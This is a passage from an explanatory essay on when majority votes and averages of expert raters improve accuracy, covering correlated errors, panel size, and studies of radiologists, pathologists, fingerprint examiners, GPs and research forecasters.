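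By the law of large numbers, which Condorcet's theorem also relies on, a growing panel's answers to any item approach the proportions in the whole pool of raters, so the vote settles on the pool's most common answer. **A very large panel is therefore right on exactly those items where the correct answer is the most common one in the pool.** (An item where the correct answer ties for first place counts as a fraction.) This rule holds for any number of options and does not involve average accuracy. If 51% of raters were right on each item, a very large panel would be right on every item. If, with two options, all raters were right on half the items and 49% were right on each of the rest, average accuracy would be 74.5%, but the panel would be right on only half the items.

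Unequal difficulty also makes raters' errors correlated, even if the raters never meet. In the example, two raters are both wrong on 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 22% of items. If their errors were unrelated across items, this would be 0.4², or 16%. When one rater is wrong, the item is more likely to be a hard one, so the other rater is more likely to be wrong too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot stops raters from copying each other but does not make their errors independent, because they share evidence, training, concepts and working conditions. Two judges who never speak to each other can still believe the same convincing but lying witness. One way to restore independence is to consider only cases that are alike in all these respects. But some groups of such cases are misleading, so most people get them wrong and Condorcet's requirement that p exceed one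 half fails. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible, but concludes that weaker assumptions can still support the claim that larger groups are more reliable.

It proposes the weaker assumption that accuracy on an item is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. The example above violates this condition, since 40% of items have an accuracy of 30% and none has an accuracy of 70%. If the hard items had an accuracy of 20% instead, the condition would hold, because they would be as far below one half as the easy items are above it, and they are less common. A single rater would then be right 56% of the time and a panel of three 57.9%, and accuracy would keep rising towards 60% as the panel grew. Depending on the mix of items, the accuracy of a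 majority vote can either level off or peak and then decline as the panel grows.

### Are small panels better?

In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos used simulations and mathematical analysis to argue that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate on average across tasks of different difficulty. They noted that committees rarely have more than 40 members, although wisdom is usually attributed to large crowds. One of their conditions is that accuracy on easy tasks is further above chance than accuracy on hard tasks is below it. The two-difficulty example meets this condition, with accuracies 30 points above chance and 20 points below. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, puts the best size at around five to seven randomly selected members for decisions such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. The full study was published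 in 2018.

Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, had reached a similar conclusion about animals. They modelled groups, such as schools of fish, that choose between two options by majority. In one of their models, the animals follow a cue, such as a smell in the water, whose reliability changes for the whole group at once. The reliability is r + e with probability g and r − e otherwise. If r − e is below one half, a very large group is right only when the reliability is r + e, so its accuracy is g. The two-difficulty example is the same model with g = 0.6, r = 0.55 and e = 0.25.

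Kao and Couzin attribute the advantage of small groups to chance. When an item misleads most reviewers, a small panel will sometimes happen to have a majority who got it right, but a large panel almost never will. On easy items, the same random variation makes small panels less accurate.

But this is weak evidence that real panels should be small. In the model with changing reliability, Kao and Couzin found that moderate sizes are best in only a small region of the possible settings. Elsewhere the best size is usually either one or as large as possible. They also measured how common each outcome is across all mathematically possible settings, and the proportions in real situations may be different. Choosing exactly the best size can also add very little accuracy. In the two-difficulty example, panels of three and eleven are equally accurate, and the best panel beats them by less than one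 percentage point.

### When some raters share a source

In another of Kao and Couzin's models, a minority can control a large panel. Each rater relies either on independent evidence or on a source that looks the same to everyone who consults it. Suppose 75% of raters use independent evidence and are each right 60% of the time. The other 25% all rely on the same published report, which is right 70% of the time.

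In a very large panel, the three quarters of raters who don't read the report rely on independent evidence, and 60% of them are right, which is 0.75 × 0.6 = 45% of the whole panel. If the report is right, the raters who use it bring the total to 70% and the panel decides correctly, but if the report is wrong, the total stays at 45% and the panel decides wrongly. The panel is therefore right exactly when the report is, which is 70% of the time.

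Without the report, the majority vote of these independent raters would approach 100% accuracy as their numbers grew. For the majority to be right even when the report is wrong, correct independent raters must make up more than half of the whole panel. If independent evidence is right 60% of the time, more than 83% of raters (0.5 / 0.6) must rely on it. Better independent evidence lets a panel tolerate more raters who follow a common source. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, only 56% of raters need to rely on it.

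Experts in a field tend to read the same guidelines and textbooks, so adding panel members from the same training programme may provide very little new evidence.

### How many independent raters is a panel worth?

When raters give numerical scores and the panel averages them, there is a simple way to measure the cost of shared errors. Suppose that each rater's error has variance s² and that the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r. We can then think of each error as the sum of a part that all raters share, with variance r × s², and an individual part, with variance (1 − r) × s². Averaging n raters leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the individual part by n:

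error variance of the average = r × s² + (1 − r) × s² / n = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

A panel of N independent raters would have an error variance of s²/N. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent raters:

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When r is 0.3, ten raters are worth 10 / 3.7, or 2.7, independent ones, and a hundred are worth 3.26. As n grows, N approaches 1/r, so no panel can be worth more than about 3.3 independent raters. The second rater adds about 0.54 of an independent rater, and the tenth adds only 0.06.

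In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived such limits for sources whose errors jointly follow a bell curve, and showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Because this result was surprising, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) explained the intuition behind it in terms of how much new information an extra expert adds when correlated with the existing ones. If most of a new forecaster's error can be predicted from the others' errors, only the remainder can help cancel theirs.

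Earlier researchers had found the same levelling off by measuring how well judgments track a reference standard. Robert Libby and Roger Blashfield, in *Performance of a Composite as a Function of the Number of Judges* (1978), reported that most of the improvement came from the first three judges. In the same year, Robin Hogarth's *A Note on Aggregating Opinions* analysed the question mathematically and found limited gains beyond 8 to 12 experts. The calculation uses the average correlation v between one rater's scores and the reference standard, and the average correlation c between the scores of two raters:

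correlation of the panel's average with the reference standard = v × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c))

If v and c are both 0.4, one rater's scores correlate at 0.40 with the reference standard, the average of three raters at 0.52, of five at 0.55 and of ten at 0.59. The limit is 0.63. Three raters provide half of the possible improvement and ten provide about four fifths, roughly in line with both papers from 1978. *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity* (1990) reports that a simple equation predicts the accuracy of averaged judgments extremely well for any number of judges.

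The correlation c in this formula differs from r because two raters who both track the reference standard will give correlated scores even if their errors are unrelated. In the example, tracking the reference standard accounts for only 0.4² = 0.16 of the correlation of 0.40, and shared errors account for the other 0.24. Without shared errors, c would be 0.16 and a very large panel would track the reference standard almost perfectly.

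The formula for the reliability of an average, which Erosheva and colleagues applied to grant reviews, has the same denominator. But a higher correlation between raters increases this reliability, because the formula counts everything they share, including errors, as a real difference between the items.

### Why the formula doesn't work for votes

Putting the effective number of raters into Condorcet's formula gives wrong answers. In the two-difficulty example, the correlation between two raters' errors is 0.25, so a very large panel would count as four independent raters. Four independent raters who are each right 60% of the time reach 64.8% accuracy by majority vote, with ties broken at random. The actual panel's accuracy never exceeds about 63%, and it approaches 60% as the panel grows.

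An average gets closer to the truth whenever errors partly cancel, but a majority vote improves only if the right answer gains enough support to win. Whether that happens depends on how accuracy is distributed across the items, which a single correlation cannot describe. For example, two sets of yes-or-no items can have the same average accuracy and the same correlation between raters' errors, yet benefit differently from a majority vote.

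| | Set A | Set B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on individual items | 95% on half, 55% on half | 85% on four fifths, 35% on one fifth |
| Average accuracy of one rater | 75% | 75% |
| Correlation of errors between two raters | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of a vote with 3 raters | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy of a vote with 21 raters | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Accuracy of a vote with a very large panel | 100% | 80% |

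The effective number formula gives both sets the same ceiling of 4.7 independent raters. But in set A most of the pool always favors the right answer, so a large enough panel will get everything right by majority vote, while in set B voting cannot exceed 80% accuracy. Voting works better in set B when panels are small, so a small pilot study could easily mislead someone choosing a panel size.

Krishna Ladha, in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), showed that majority voting keeps its advantage if the average correlation between voters is low enough. For raters who are only slightly better than chance, the correlation may have to be very low. Suppose that on 60% of items two thirds of raters are right, and on the rest just under half are. Average accuracy is almost exactly 60% and the correlation of errors is under 0.03, but a very large panel is still right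 on only 60% of items.

However, only an enormous panel would get close to this limit. On an item where 49.9% of raters are right, a vote among 21 people is close to a coin toss, so a panel of that size would be right on about 77% of all items. The limit for very large panels is a good guide to the accuracy of a panel of 20 only if raters clearly favour one answer on most items.

### A plateau in ratings of research pitches

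These results help to interpret a plateau reported by Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*. Journal editors and junior researchers sorted 120 management research pitches into four equally common tiers, and their ratings were scored against the standing of the journal that published the paper behind each pitch. Only about three editors rated each pitch, so the evidence on panel size comes from the junior researchers. A single junior researcher was right 31.7% of the time on average, and a plurality vote of all the junior raters, about 21 per pitch, was right on 40.0% of the pitches. Accuracy stopped rising at about ten raters. Gong and colleagues call this a structural ceiling on what aggregation can achieve.

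Accuracy levelled off near 40%, even though the raters agreed so little (kappas of about 0.03 to 0.05) that their errors might seem independent. If independent raters favoured the right answer on every pitch, their majority vote would keep improving as the panel grew. For example, if every pitch were equally hard and wrong answers were evenly spread, raters with an accuracy of 31.7% would reach 41% in panels of ten and 49% in panels of 21. With only 120 pitches, the gap between 49% and 40% is about two standard errors, so luck could explain some of it. But the gap and the plateau together suggest that the right tier was often not the most common answer, or that its lead was too small for 21 raters to reveal.

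The low agreement doesn't rule out shared errors either. Under the same assumptions of equal difficulty and evenly spread errors, kappa would be only about 0.01. The raters agreed more than that, so something else must have raised their agreement. Perhaps a few pitches were much easier than the rest, or some wrong answers were popular.

A few easy pitches would be enough to produce all of these figures. Suppose that raters are right about 58% of the time on a fifth of the pitches and guess on the rest. One rater's accuracy would be about 32%, and kappa would be 0.04. The vote would be right on 38% of pitches with ten raters and 40% with 21. It could not go any higher, because it would already get nearly all of the easy pitches and a quarter of the others right. The raters' errors on any given pitch would be independent, and accuracy would level off because they had no useful information about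 most of the pitches.

Some wrong answers also appear to have been popular, at least among the editors. Their majority vote recognised only 23% of the exceptional pitches and 30% of the limited ones, because editors were reluctant to use the extreme tiers. If most raters call an exceptional pitch "strong", adding more raters will only confirm the mistake. Missing information could have the same effect. The pitches left out detailed methods and findings, which presumably helped decide where the papers were published, so everyone would have underrated a modest idea backed by an excellent study.

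A few hundred ratings per pitch would help to separate these explanations. If raters know nothing about a pitch, their votes would stay evenly split between the tiers. If they favor a wrong answer, it would win clearly. If they slightly favor the right answer, its lead would gradually become visible, and the apparent ceiling at 40% would be only a period of slow improvement.

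## How much has voting gained in medicine and fingerprint comparison?

Whether voting helps depends on how accuracy is spread across the items, so researchers have to measure the benefit separately in each profession. They usually collect independent judgments from many experts, group them into panels of different sizes and compare each panel's answers with a reference standard.

Many of these studies count two kinds of error separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases a rater flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases the rater clears. A *false positive* is a healthy case the rater flags, so the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity. A single doctor can raise sensitivity by flagging more cases, but this normally lowers specificity. Voting can improve both at once, because the majority can overrule a false positive on one case and a miss on another.

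### Mammograms

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, analysed 16,813 readings of 182 screening mammograms (breast X-rays) by 101 American radiologists. In each reading, a radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The reference standard was whether she had cancer. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of the women without it.

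The researchers used a computer to draw 2,500 random panels of each size, up to 15 radiologists, and took each panel's majority decision on each mammogram. Larger panels recalled more of the women with cancer and fewer of those without it. The gains levelled off at around nine radiologists.

Wolf and colleagues also tried a *quorum rule*, in which the panel recalls a woman if the share of votes for recall reaches a chosen threshold, not necessarily half. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women. They chose the threshold using half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half. A panel of five could either raise sensitivity to 86.1% with about the same false-positive rate as one radiologist, or cut the false-positive rate to 22.6% with about the same sensitivity.

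Suppose 50 of 10,000 women have cancer. At these rates, one radiologist would find 38 of the cancers and recall about 3,340 healthy women. A panel of five could either find 43 cancers while recalling the same number of healthy women, or find 38 and recall about 1,100 fewer healthy women.

These gains are much smaller than Condorcet's formula predicts. If radiologists made independent errors and every mammogram were equally hard, a simple majority of five would have a sensitivity of 91% and a false-positive rate of 21%. *Youden's index*, a common way to combine the two rates, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a rater who can't tell diseased cases from healthy ones and 1 for a perfect rater. One radiologist scores 0.43, the panels of five scored about 0.53, and the formula predicts 0.69. The real panels achieved only about 40% of the predicted improvement, presumably because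 many radiologists misread the same mammograms.

### False positives and misses

In several other studies, voting removed false positives more thoroughly than misses. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, asked 32 people, from medical students to specialist pathologists, to find dividing cells in 48 images of meningiomas, a type of brain tumour. Pathologists use such cells to grade tumours. Three doctors had identified 88 dividing cells as the reference standard, with the help of an antibody stain that marks them. The participants could see suggestions from an AI model, and the researchers excluded three people who hardly used them.

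They then drew 100 random panels of each odd size from 3 to 27 and kept the cells that more than half of a panel's members had marked. They reported *precision*, the share of marked cells that were dividing, instead of specificity.

| Panel size | Precision | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82.4% | 81.7% |
| 3 | 90.2% | 84.3% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 85.0% |
| 7 | 93.4% | 85.1% |
| 9 | 93.4% | 85.0% |

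On these averages, one person makes about 15 false positives and 16 misses, while a panel of nine makes about 5 false positives and 13 misses. The rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant. Participants often marked wrong cells, but usually different ones, so few of these errors won a majority. Their misses must have fallen on the same cells more often, because an odd-sized panel misses a cell only if more than half of its members do. The AI model may have contributed to this. Its sensitivity was 84.1%, close to the level where the panels stopped improving, as one would expect if people relied on the same suggestions for the hardest cells.

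Fingerprint examiners show a similar pattern. *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* (Tangen, Kent and Searston, 2020) tested 36 examiners from four Australian police forces, with an average of 16 years of experience. Each examiner compared 48 pairs of prints, half from the same finger and half from different fingers. Students had left the prints on objects such as glass and wood, so the researchers knew where each one came from. They made the different-finger pairs hard by searching a database of about 67 million prints for the closest lookalikes.

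Examiners had 20 seconds for most pairs. Working alone, they recognised 71% of the same-finger pairs and wrongly matched 8.5% of the different-finger pairs. Majority voting improved both figures until the panel reached about nine examiners. At best, it raised the share of same-finger pairs recognised by 12 percentage points, to about 83%, and cut the share of different-finger pairs wrongly matched by 8 points, to below 1%. This eliminated nearly all of the wrong matches but fewer than half of the missed ones.

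Voting reduced false positives by a larger proportion than misses, partly because false positives were rarer to begin with. If examiners erred independently and all pairs of the same kind were equally hard, a panel of nine would reduce a false-positive rate of 8.5% to about 0.04%, but a miss rate of 29% only to about 9%. The actual miss rate levelled off at about 17%, so around four of the 24 same-finger pairs probably misled most examiners.

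Each examiner also judged four pairs without a time limit. In these judgments, sensitivity was 85% for individuals and 96% for panels of three, and the false-positive rate was 2.8% for individuals and zero for panels. The zero is based on little data. Only three examiners judged each pair without a time limit, so each pair had only one possible panel. Individuals made 2 false-positive errors in 72 judgments, and the panels avoided both only because the errors fell on different pairs.

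Tangen and colleagues gave the same test to 36 novices and found that voting can increase errors. With 20 seconds per pair, the novices recognised as many same-finger pairs as the experts but wrongly matched half of the different-finger pairs. Voting raised their sensitivity by up to 19 points but left their false-positive rate at about 50%, even in panels of 35. Without a time limit, individual novices wrongly matched 60% of the different-finger pairs, and panels of three wrongly matched 71%. (Tangen, Kent and Searston's *Correction* (2023) lowered the last figure from the 79% in the original article.) These novices did worse than chance on different-finger pairs, so a majority was more likely to be wrong than one person.

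The evidence from spinal images is more mixed. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) used readings of 300 lower-spine X-rays by 13 chiropractors and radiologists. Fifty showed a serious abnormality, such as a fracture or an infection, according to a reference standard based on clinical findings, laboratory results and further scans. The researchers drew 250 random panels of each odd size from three to nine. Every panel had a higher Youden's index than its average member, and the increase from one rater to three brought the largest improvement.

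Specificity rose at every panel size, but by the researchers' main test the gain in sensitivity was statistically significant only with seven or nine raters, possibly because there were only 50 abnormal X-rays and 250 normal ones, which made estimates of sensitivity less precise. In a second data set, 14 raters read magnetic resonance images, with four or five raters per image, and panels of three raised both sensitivity and specificity. However, the reference standard for those images was itself the opinion of two or three senior radiologists.

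### Diagnosis without a list of options

Most doctors have to think of the right disease among thousands, which is harder than answering a yes-or-no question about a single image. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues studied this harder task in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019), using data from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors and medical students practise on cases that other users have written up. The study covered 1,572 cases and 2,069 users, with ten answers per case. About 59% of the users were doctors in specialist training, 21% were fully trained doctors and 20% were students. The reference standard was the diagnosis, or list of possible diagnoses, that the case's author had in mind.

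Each user gave a ranked list of diagnoses, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if any of the first three matched the reference standard. They combined users' lists with a method closer to a ranked ballot than to a majority vote. They gave one point to each user's first diagnosis, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. They counted the panel as correct if the reference diagnosis was among the three with the highest total points.

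| Panel size | Correct diagnosis in the top three |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 5 | 80.3% |
| 9 | 85.6% |

Adding a second user raised accuracy by 12.5 points here because a list of three diagnoses can include both users' first choices. In a vote between two options with ties broken at random, a second rater doesn't improve accuracy.

A top-three list is easier to get right than a single answer. Suppose nine doctors each name one diagnosis. Four choose pneumonia, three choose heart failure and two choose a blood clot in the lung. If the patient has a clot, the panel's top three includes the correct diagnosis, even though seven of the nine doctors missed it. A plurality vote would have chosen pneumonia. The longer list can help doctors decide which tests to order, but they still have to choose which disease to treat.

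The scoring rule makes a large difference to measured accuracy. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, dermatologists were right 38% of the time when any of three diagnoses counted, but only 27% of the time when only their leading diagnosis did. In Barnett and colleagues' study, the accuracy of panels of nine fell from 85.6% to 70.3% when only the top diagnosis on the combined list counted, which was still better than the 62.5% that individuals achieved with three attempts.

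The fairest comparison with an ordinary vote allows one diagnosis per user and one answer per panel. Scored this way, panels of nine beat individuals by 19.7 points, so the generous scoring is not the main reason for the headline gain of 23 points.

Panels of doctors and students from other fields were also more accurate than specialists. On 166 cases within their own field, 54 specialists were right 66.3% of the time by the top-three rule. Panels of two from other fields were right 77.7% of the time, and panels of nine were right 85.5% of the time.

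Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, identified a possible flaw in this study. A disease often has several names, and they say the study merged different names for the correct diagnosis but not for wrong ones. Suppose four users give the correct diagnosis and five give the same wrong one, but three of the five write "heart attack" and two write "myocardial infarction". The correct diagnosis would win with four votes, although most users made the same error.

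To avoid this problem, they matched every diagnosis automatically to a standard dictionary of medical terms that groups synonyms together. They could match the correct diagnosis in 1,333 of the same 1,572 cases. By the top-three rule, individuals were right 46% of the time and panels of ten 76%. Both figures are lower than in the earlier study, probably because the software required an exact match. Accuracy was considerably higher when slightly broader or narrower terms also counted.

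The gain of 30 points suggests that uneven treatment of synonyms did not create the benefit of pooling. But the automatic method may still exaggerate that benefit. The software dropped more than one in eight of the users' diagnoses because it could not match them. An individual who described the right disease in unusual words would therefore get no credit, but someone else on a panel might well use the standard name. So some of the gain could come from correcting the software's failures instead of the doctors' errors.

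### Cases that voting made worse

Voting can lower accuracy in some cases even when it raises the average. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) used two experiments with British general practitioners (GPs). In one, GPs diagnosed nine written cases online. In the other, 30 GPs met actors who played 12 patients. The GPs could ask for more information, such as test results, and only one diagnosis fitted all of the evidence in each case.

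Without help from software, GPs were right 63% of the time on the written cases and 48% of the time with the actors. The researchers formed panels of three to nine and took the most common diagnosis, breaking ties at random. Average accuracy rose with panel size in both experiments.

They also tested software that suggested possible diagnoses early in the consultation, which raised individual accuracy to 69% on the written cases and 57% with the actors. On the written cases, a majority vote of three unaided GPs was about as accurate as one GP with the software, so voting gained about 6 points, and larger panels gained more. With the actors, a vote of nine unaided GPs was still slightly less accurate than one GP with the software, so voting gained less than 9 points.

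Results for individual cases explain the difference. Voting improved accuracy in eight of the nine written cases, but it reduced accuracy in five of the 12 cases with actors. In those five, the correct answer was not the most common one. GPs did not always ask for the most informative test, and if most of them skip the same test, voting can't make up for it. When GPs had the software, voting reduced accuracy in only two of the 12 cases. The software probably made the correct diagnosis more common, which would make voting more useful.

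A clinic that adopted voting would not know in advance which cases voting would harm. In such a case, someone with only the nine GPs' votes would see a clear majority for the wrong diagnosis and might reasonably feel more confident in it.

### Can a panel beat its best member?

Wolf and colleagues found that, on average across thousands of random panels, radiologists voting together beat even the best member of their panel. In a 2016 follow-up, Kurvers and colleagues examined when this holds, using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, panels beat their best member only if the members were similarly accurate; otherwise, the best doctor did better alone.

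Consider as a hypothetical example two panels of three independent raters. The members of panel A are right 80%, 75% and 70% of the time, and those of panel B 90%, 70% and 65% of the time. Both panels average 75%, and a majority vote in either is right about 85% of the time. That is better than the best member of panel A but worse than the best member of panel B.

The majority overrules the best member only when both other members disagree with that member. In panel A, overruling the best member corrects an error on 10.5% of items and replaces a right answer with a wrong one on 6%. In panel B, it corrects an error on 4.6% and replaces a right answer with a wrong one on 9.5%, because the best member is rarely wrong and the other two often are.

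In their study of spinal images, Kurvers and colleagues estimated when the majority of a three-person panel is more accurate than its best rater. They used 70% of the images to measure each rater's Youden's index and identify the best rater, then compared that rater with the majority on the remaining images. Using separate images matters because the top rater on one set may have been partly lucky. The majority did better when the members' indices differed by less than 0.17 on average, and the best rater did better above that threshold. If each rater's sensitivity equals their specificity, the average difference is 0.13 in panel A and 0.33 in panel B, so the threshold gives the right answer for both.

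The figure of 0.17 comes from only 27 raters, so it may not apply elsewhere. Members also need to be similarly accurate for voting to beat the best of them, but not for it to beat the average member. A hospital with no reliable record of which doctor is best can't choose that doctor, so the relevant comparison is with the average doctor. In the spinal study, voting beat the average member even though the raters' accuracy varied.

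### Panels that never met

For all the panels described above, the experts worked alone, and researchers combined their answers afterwards by computer. This guarantees that the experts didn't influence each other, and it lets researchers test thousands of combinations with little effort. But it leaves several questions about real panels unanswered.

One open question is whether people would judge as carefully if they knew that others were judging the same case. Tangen and colleagues warn that examiners might feel less responsible for a shared decision and rely on colleagues to catch their mistakes. Even a slight drop in everyone's accuracy could cancel much of the gain from voting in a panel of three. For example, if three independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If their accuracy fell to 71%, the majority would be right about 80% of the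 time, the same as one careful rater.

Real experts also often know each other's opinions. In some fingerprint bureaus, the examiner who verifies a match knows what the first examiner concluded. In Europe, two radiologists commonly read each mammogram separately and then discuss any disagreement. Wolf and colleagues could not compare their voting rules with such discussions, because their radiologists never discussed their disagreements.

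Other researchers have seldom made this comparison either. In *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 15 studies outside radiology and pathology that pooled medical opinions on patient cases. Eight used group discussion and six combined separate judgments, but only one compared the two. The studies' methods and outcomes differed so much that the team found it hard to judge how useful pooling is in general.

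Simulation can also make results look more certain than they are. Drawing 2,500 panels from the same 101 radiologists does not provide evidence about other radiologists or other mammograms. The problem is worse in small studies. Any two panels of nine from the 13 raters of spinal X-rays share at least five members, and only two panels of five were possible for the magnetic resonance images. Large panels from a small pool give nearly identical results because they contain nearly the same people, so the narrow spread between them does not guarantee that a panel of different raters would do equally well.

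The test conditions were unusual too. A sixth of the spinal X-rays showed a serious abnormality, far more than in ordinary practice, and half of the fingerprint pairs matched. Raters may be quicker to flag a case when they expect many positives. Twenty seconds is very little time to compare fingerprints. The Human Diagnosis Project removes cases that users find unclear, which may be the ones doctors find hardest.

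These studies measured accuracy, not patients' health. Blanchard and colleagues point out that some wrong diagnoses do much less harm than others. A doctor who mistakes a clot in the lung for a heart attack may still prescribe drugs that dissolve clots, but one who mistakes it for pneumonia will prescribe antibiotics. Counting right and wrong answers gives both errors the same weight, so it can't show how much patients would benefit from a vote.

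### Gains by panel size

Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few raters. For dividing cells, three raters achieved 71% of the precision gain and 79% of the sensitivity gain that nine did. For the online cases that people graded by hand, the figures for two and five users imply that three achieved between about 54% and 77% of the gain from nine. Radiologists and fingerprint examiners gained little from panels of more than nine.

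The table gives gains in percentage points, and a minus sign means fewer false positives. A dash means the study did not test that panel size or gives no separate figure for it in its main text. The ranges for online cases assume that accuracy rises steadily between two and five users.

| Task and measure | One to three raters | Three to nine raters | Beyond nine | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
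| Dividing cells, precision | +7.8 | +3.2 | — | +11.0 with nine |
| Dividing cells, sensitivity | +2.6 | +0.7 | — | +3.3 with nine |
| Online cases graded by hand, top three | +12.5 to +17.8 | +5 to +11 | — | +23 with nine |
| Online cases matched by software, top three | — | — | — | +30 with ten |
| GPs, written cases | About +6 | Further gains | — | — |
| GPs, actors as patients | — | — | — | Just under +9 with nine |
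| Fingerprints in 20 seconds, sensitivity | — | — | Little change | Up to +12 |
| Fingerprints in 20 seconds, false-positive rate | — | — | Little change | Up to −8 |
| Fingerprints without a time limit, sensitivity | +11 | — | — | +11 with three |
| Fingerprints without a time limit, false-positive rate | −2.8 | — | — | −2.8 with three |
| Mammograms, threshold set for sensitivity | — | — | Little change | +9.9 with five |
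| Mammograms, threshold set for false positives | — | — | Little change | −11.0 with five |
| Spinal X-rays, Youden's index | Largest gain | Smaller gains | — | — |

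## Does combining experts help when they forecast results not yet known?

A mammogram usually contains some evidence of whether the patient has cancer, even if many radiologists miss it. Forecasters may have much less evidence, because the event that will settle the question hasn't happened yet. If they know nothing useful about the answer, taking a majority vote won't make them more accurate.

### Picking the better research idea

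Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked researchers in natural language processing to predict which of two ideas would win on more standard tests. Both ideas in a pair had the same goal, such as getting a language model to ignore its safety rules. The ideas came from published papers, but the researchers saw only summaries without results, and the team discarded answers from anyone who had already read about both ideas.

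Twenty-five researchers, five on each of five topics, judged 45 pairs in total and spent about nine minutes on each judgment. Of these researchers, 68% had published on their assigned topic. Their majority vote picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could search older papers, got 29 right, or 64.4%.

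With only 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the majority vote's accuracy runs from about 35% to 63%, so the experts' vote could be moderately useful or clearly worse than guessing. The model's interval, about 50% to 77%, overlaps with it. If the experts and the model were equally accurate and their successes were unrelated, a gap of seven pairs or more would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. The evidence that the model beats guessing is much stronger, because it was right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Its lower score on the experts' 45 pairs suggests that these were unusually hard, so experts might do better on ordinary ones.

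Narrowing the confidence interval for the experts' accuracy to plus or minus three percentage points would take roughly 1,070 pairs. Finding them would be easy, since *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a collection of 11,488. But with five experts each spending nine minutes on every pair, the experiment would take about 800 hours of their time.

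### Agreement without accuracy

Wen and colleagues also report that the experts agreed with their own panel's majority 75.1% of the time. They don't give a chance level for this figure, but it is simple to calculate by supposing that five people each toss a coin for every pair.

| Split of the five votes | How often it happens | Share of people who agree with the majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 0 | 6.25% | 100% |
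| 4 to 1 | 31.25% | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 62.5% | 60% |
| Average | | 68.75% |

If the five members of a panel voted by tossing coins, each would agree with the majority 68.8% of the time on average, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Average agreement in a panel of five can't fall below 60%.

Wen and colleagues compare their 75.1% with a figure of 75.8% for reviewers' agreement on decisions at NeurIPS in 2021. But the two figures measure different things. The 75.8% is how often two separate committees made the same decision, which would have happened about 65% of the time by chance.

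The experts' 75.1% is still about 3.5 standard errors above the coin-tossers' 68.8%, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The 75.1% figure implies that any two experts on a panel agreed on between 55% and 63% of pairs of ideas, or a kappa of roughly 0.10 to 0.25 if neither answer was more popular overall. This is similar to the agreement among journal reviewers. The experts shared some opinions about what makes an idea work, but these opinions didn't help them pick winners. They may, for example, have preferred sophisticated methods. Wen and colleagues found that people were often misled when the more mathematically complex idea failed.

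If the experts agreed with each other as much when their majority was wrong about a pair as when it was right, the average expert was right about 49% of the time, the same as the majority vote.

The last human figure in the study is 60.0%, which Wen and colleagues call a ceiling for human performance. They calculated it by combining the answers of the most accurate of the five researchers on each topic. However, they chose these researchers using the same pairs they then scored them on. With an average of nine pairs per topic, luck has a large effect on who comes first. If five people each guessed on nine pairs by tossing a coin, the best of them would get 6.2 right on average, or 69%.

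The experts' 60.0% isn't evidence of skill, but it doesn't show that they did worse than random guessing either. People who share opinions get similar scores, so the best of them stands out less than the best of five independent guessers. A fairer test would identify the best researcher on some pairs and score that person on others, as Kurvers and colleagues did with readers of spinal images.

Marketing specialists show the same pattern more strongly. Companies often run *A/B tests*, which show visitors one of two versions of a web page at random to see which leads to more sales or sign-ups. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, reports that 15 specialists who predicted the winners of real A/B tests agreed with a kappa of 0.53 but did no better than chance. By Dooskin's estimate, the 15 were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which develops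 an AI system for the same task and so has a commercial interest in showing that human experts do badly. The result is still plausible, because specialists learn the same rules about what makes a good page, and a panel applying them will produce a confident majority whether or not the rules work.

### Averaging numerical forecasts

Combining forecasts worked much better when economists asked forecasters for numbers. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had academic experts and non-experts predict how much effort people would put into a task under 15 treatments. Some treatments varied the pay for each unit of work, and others used ideas from behavioural economics. The experts' average forecast came close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

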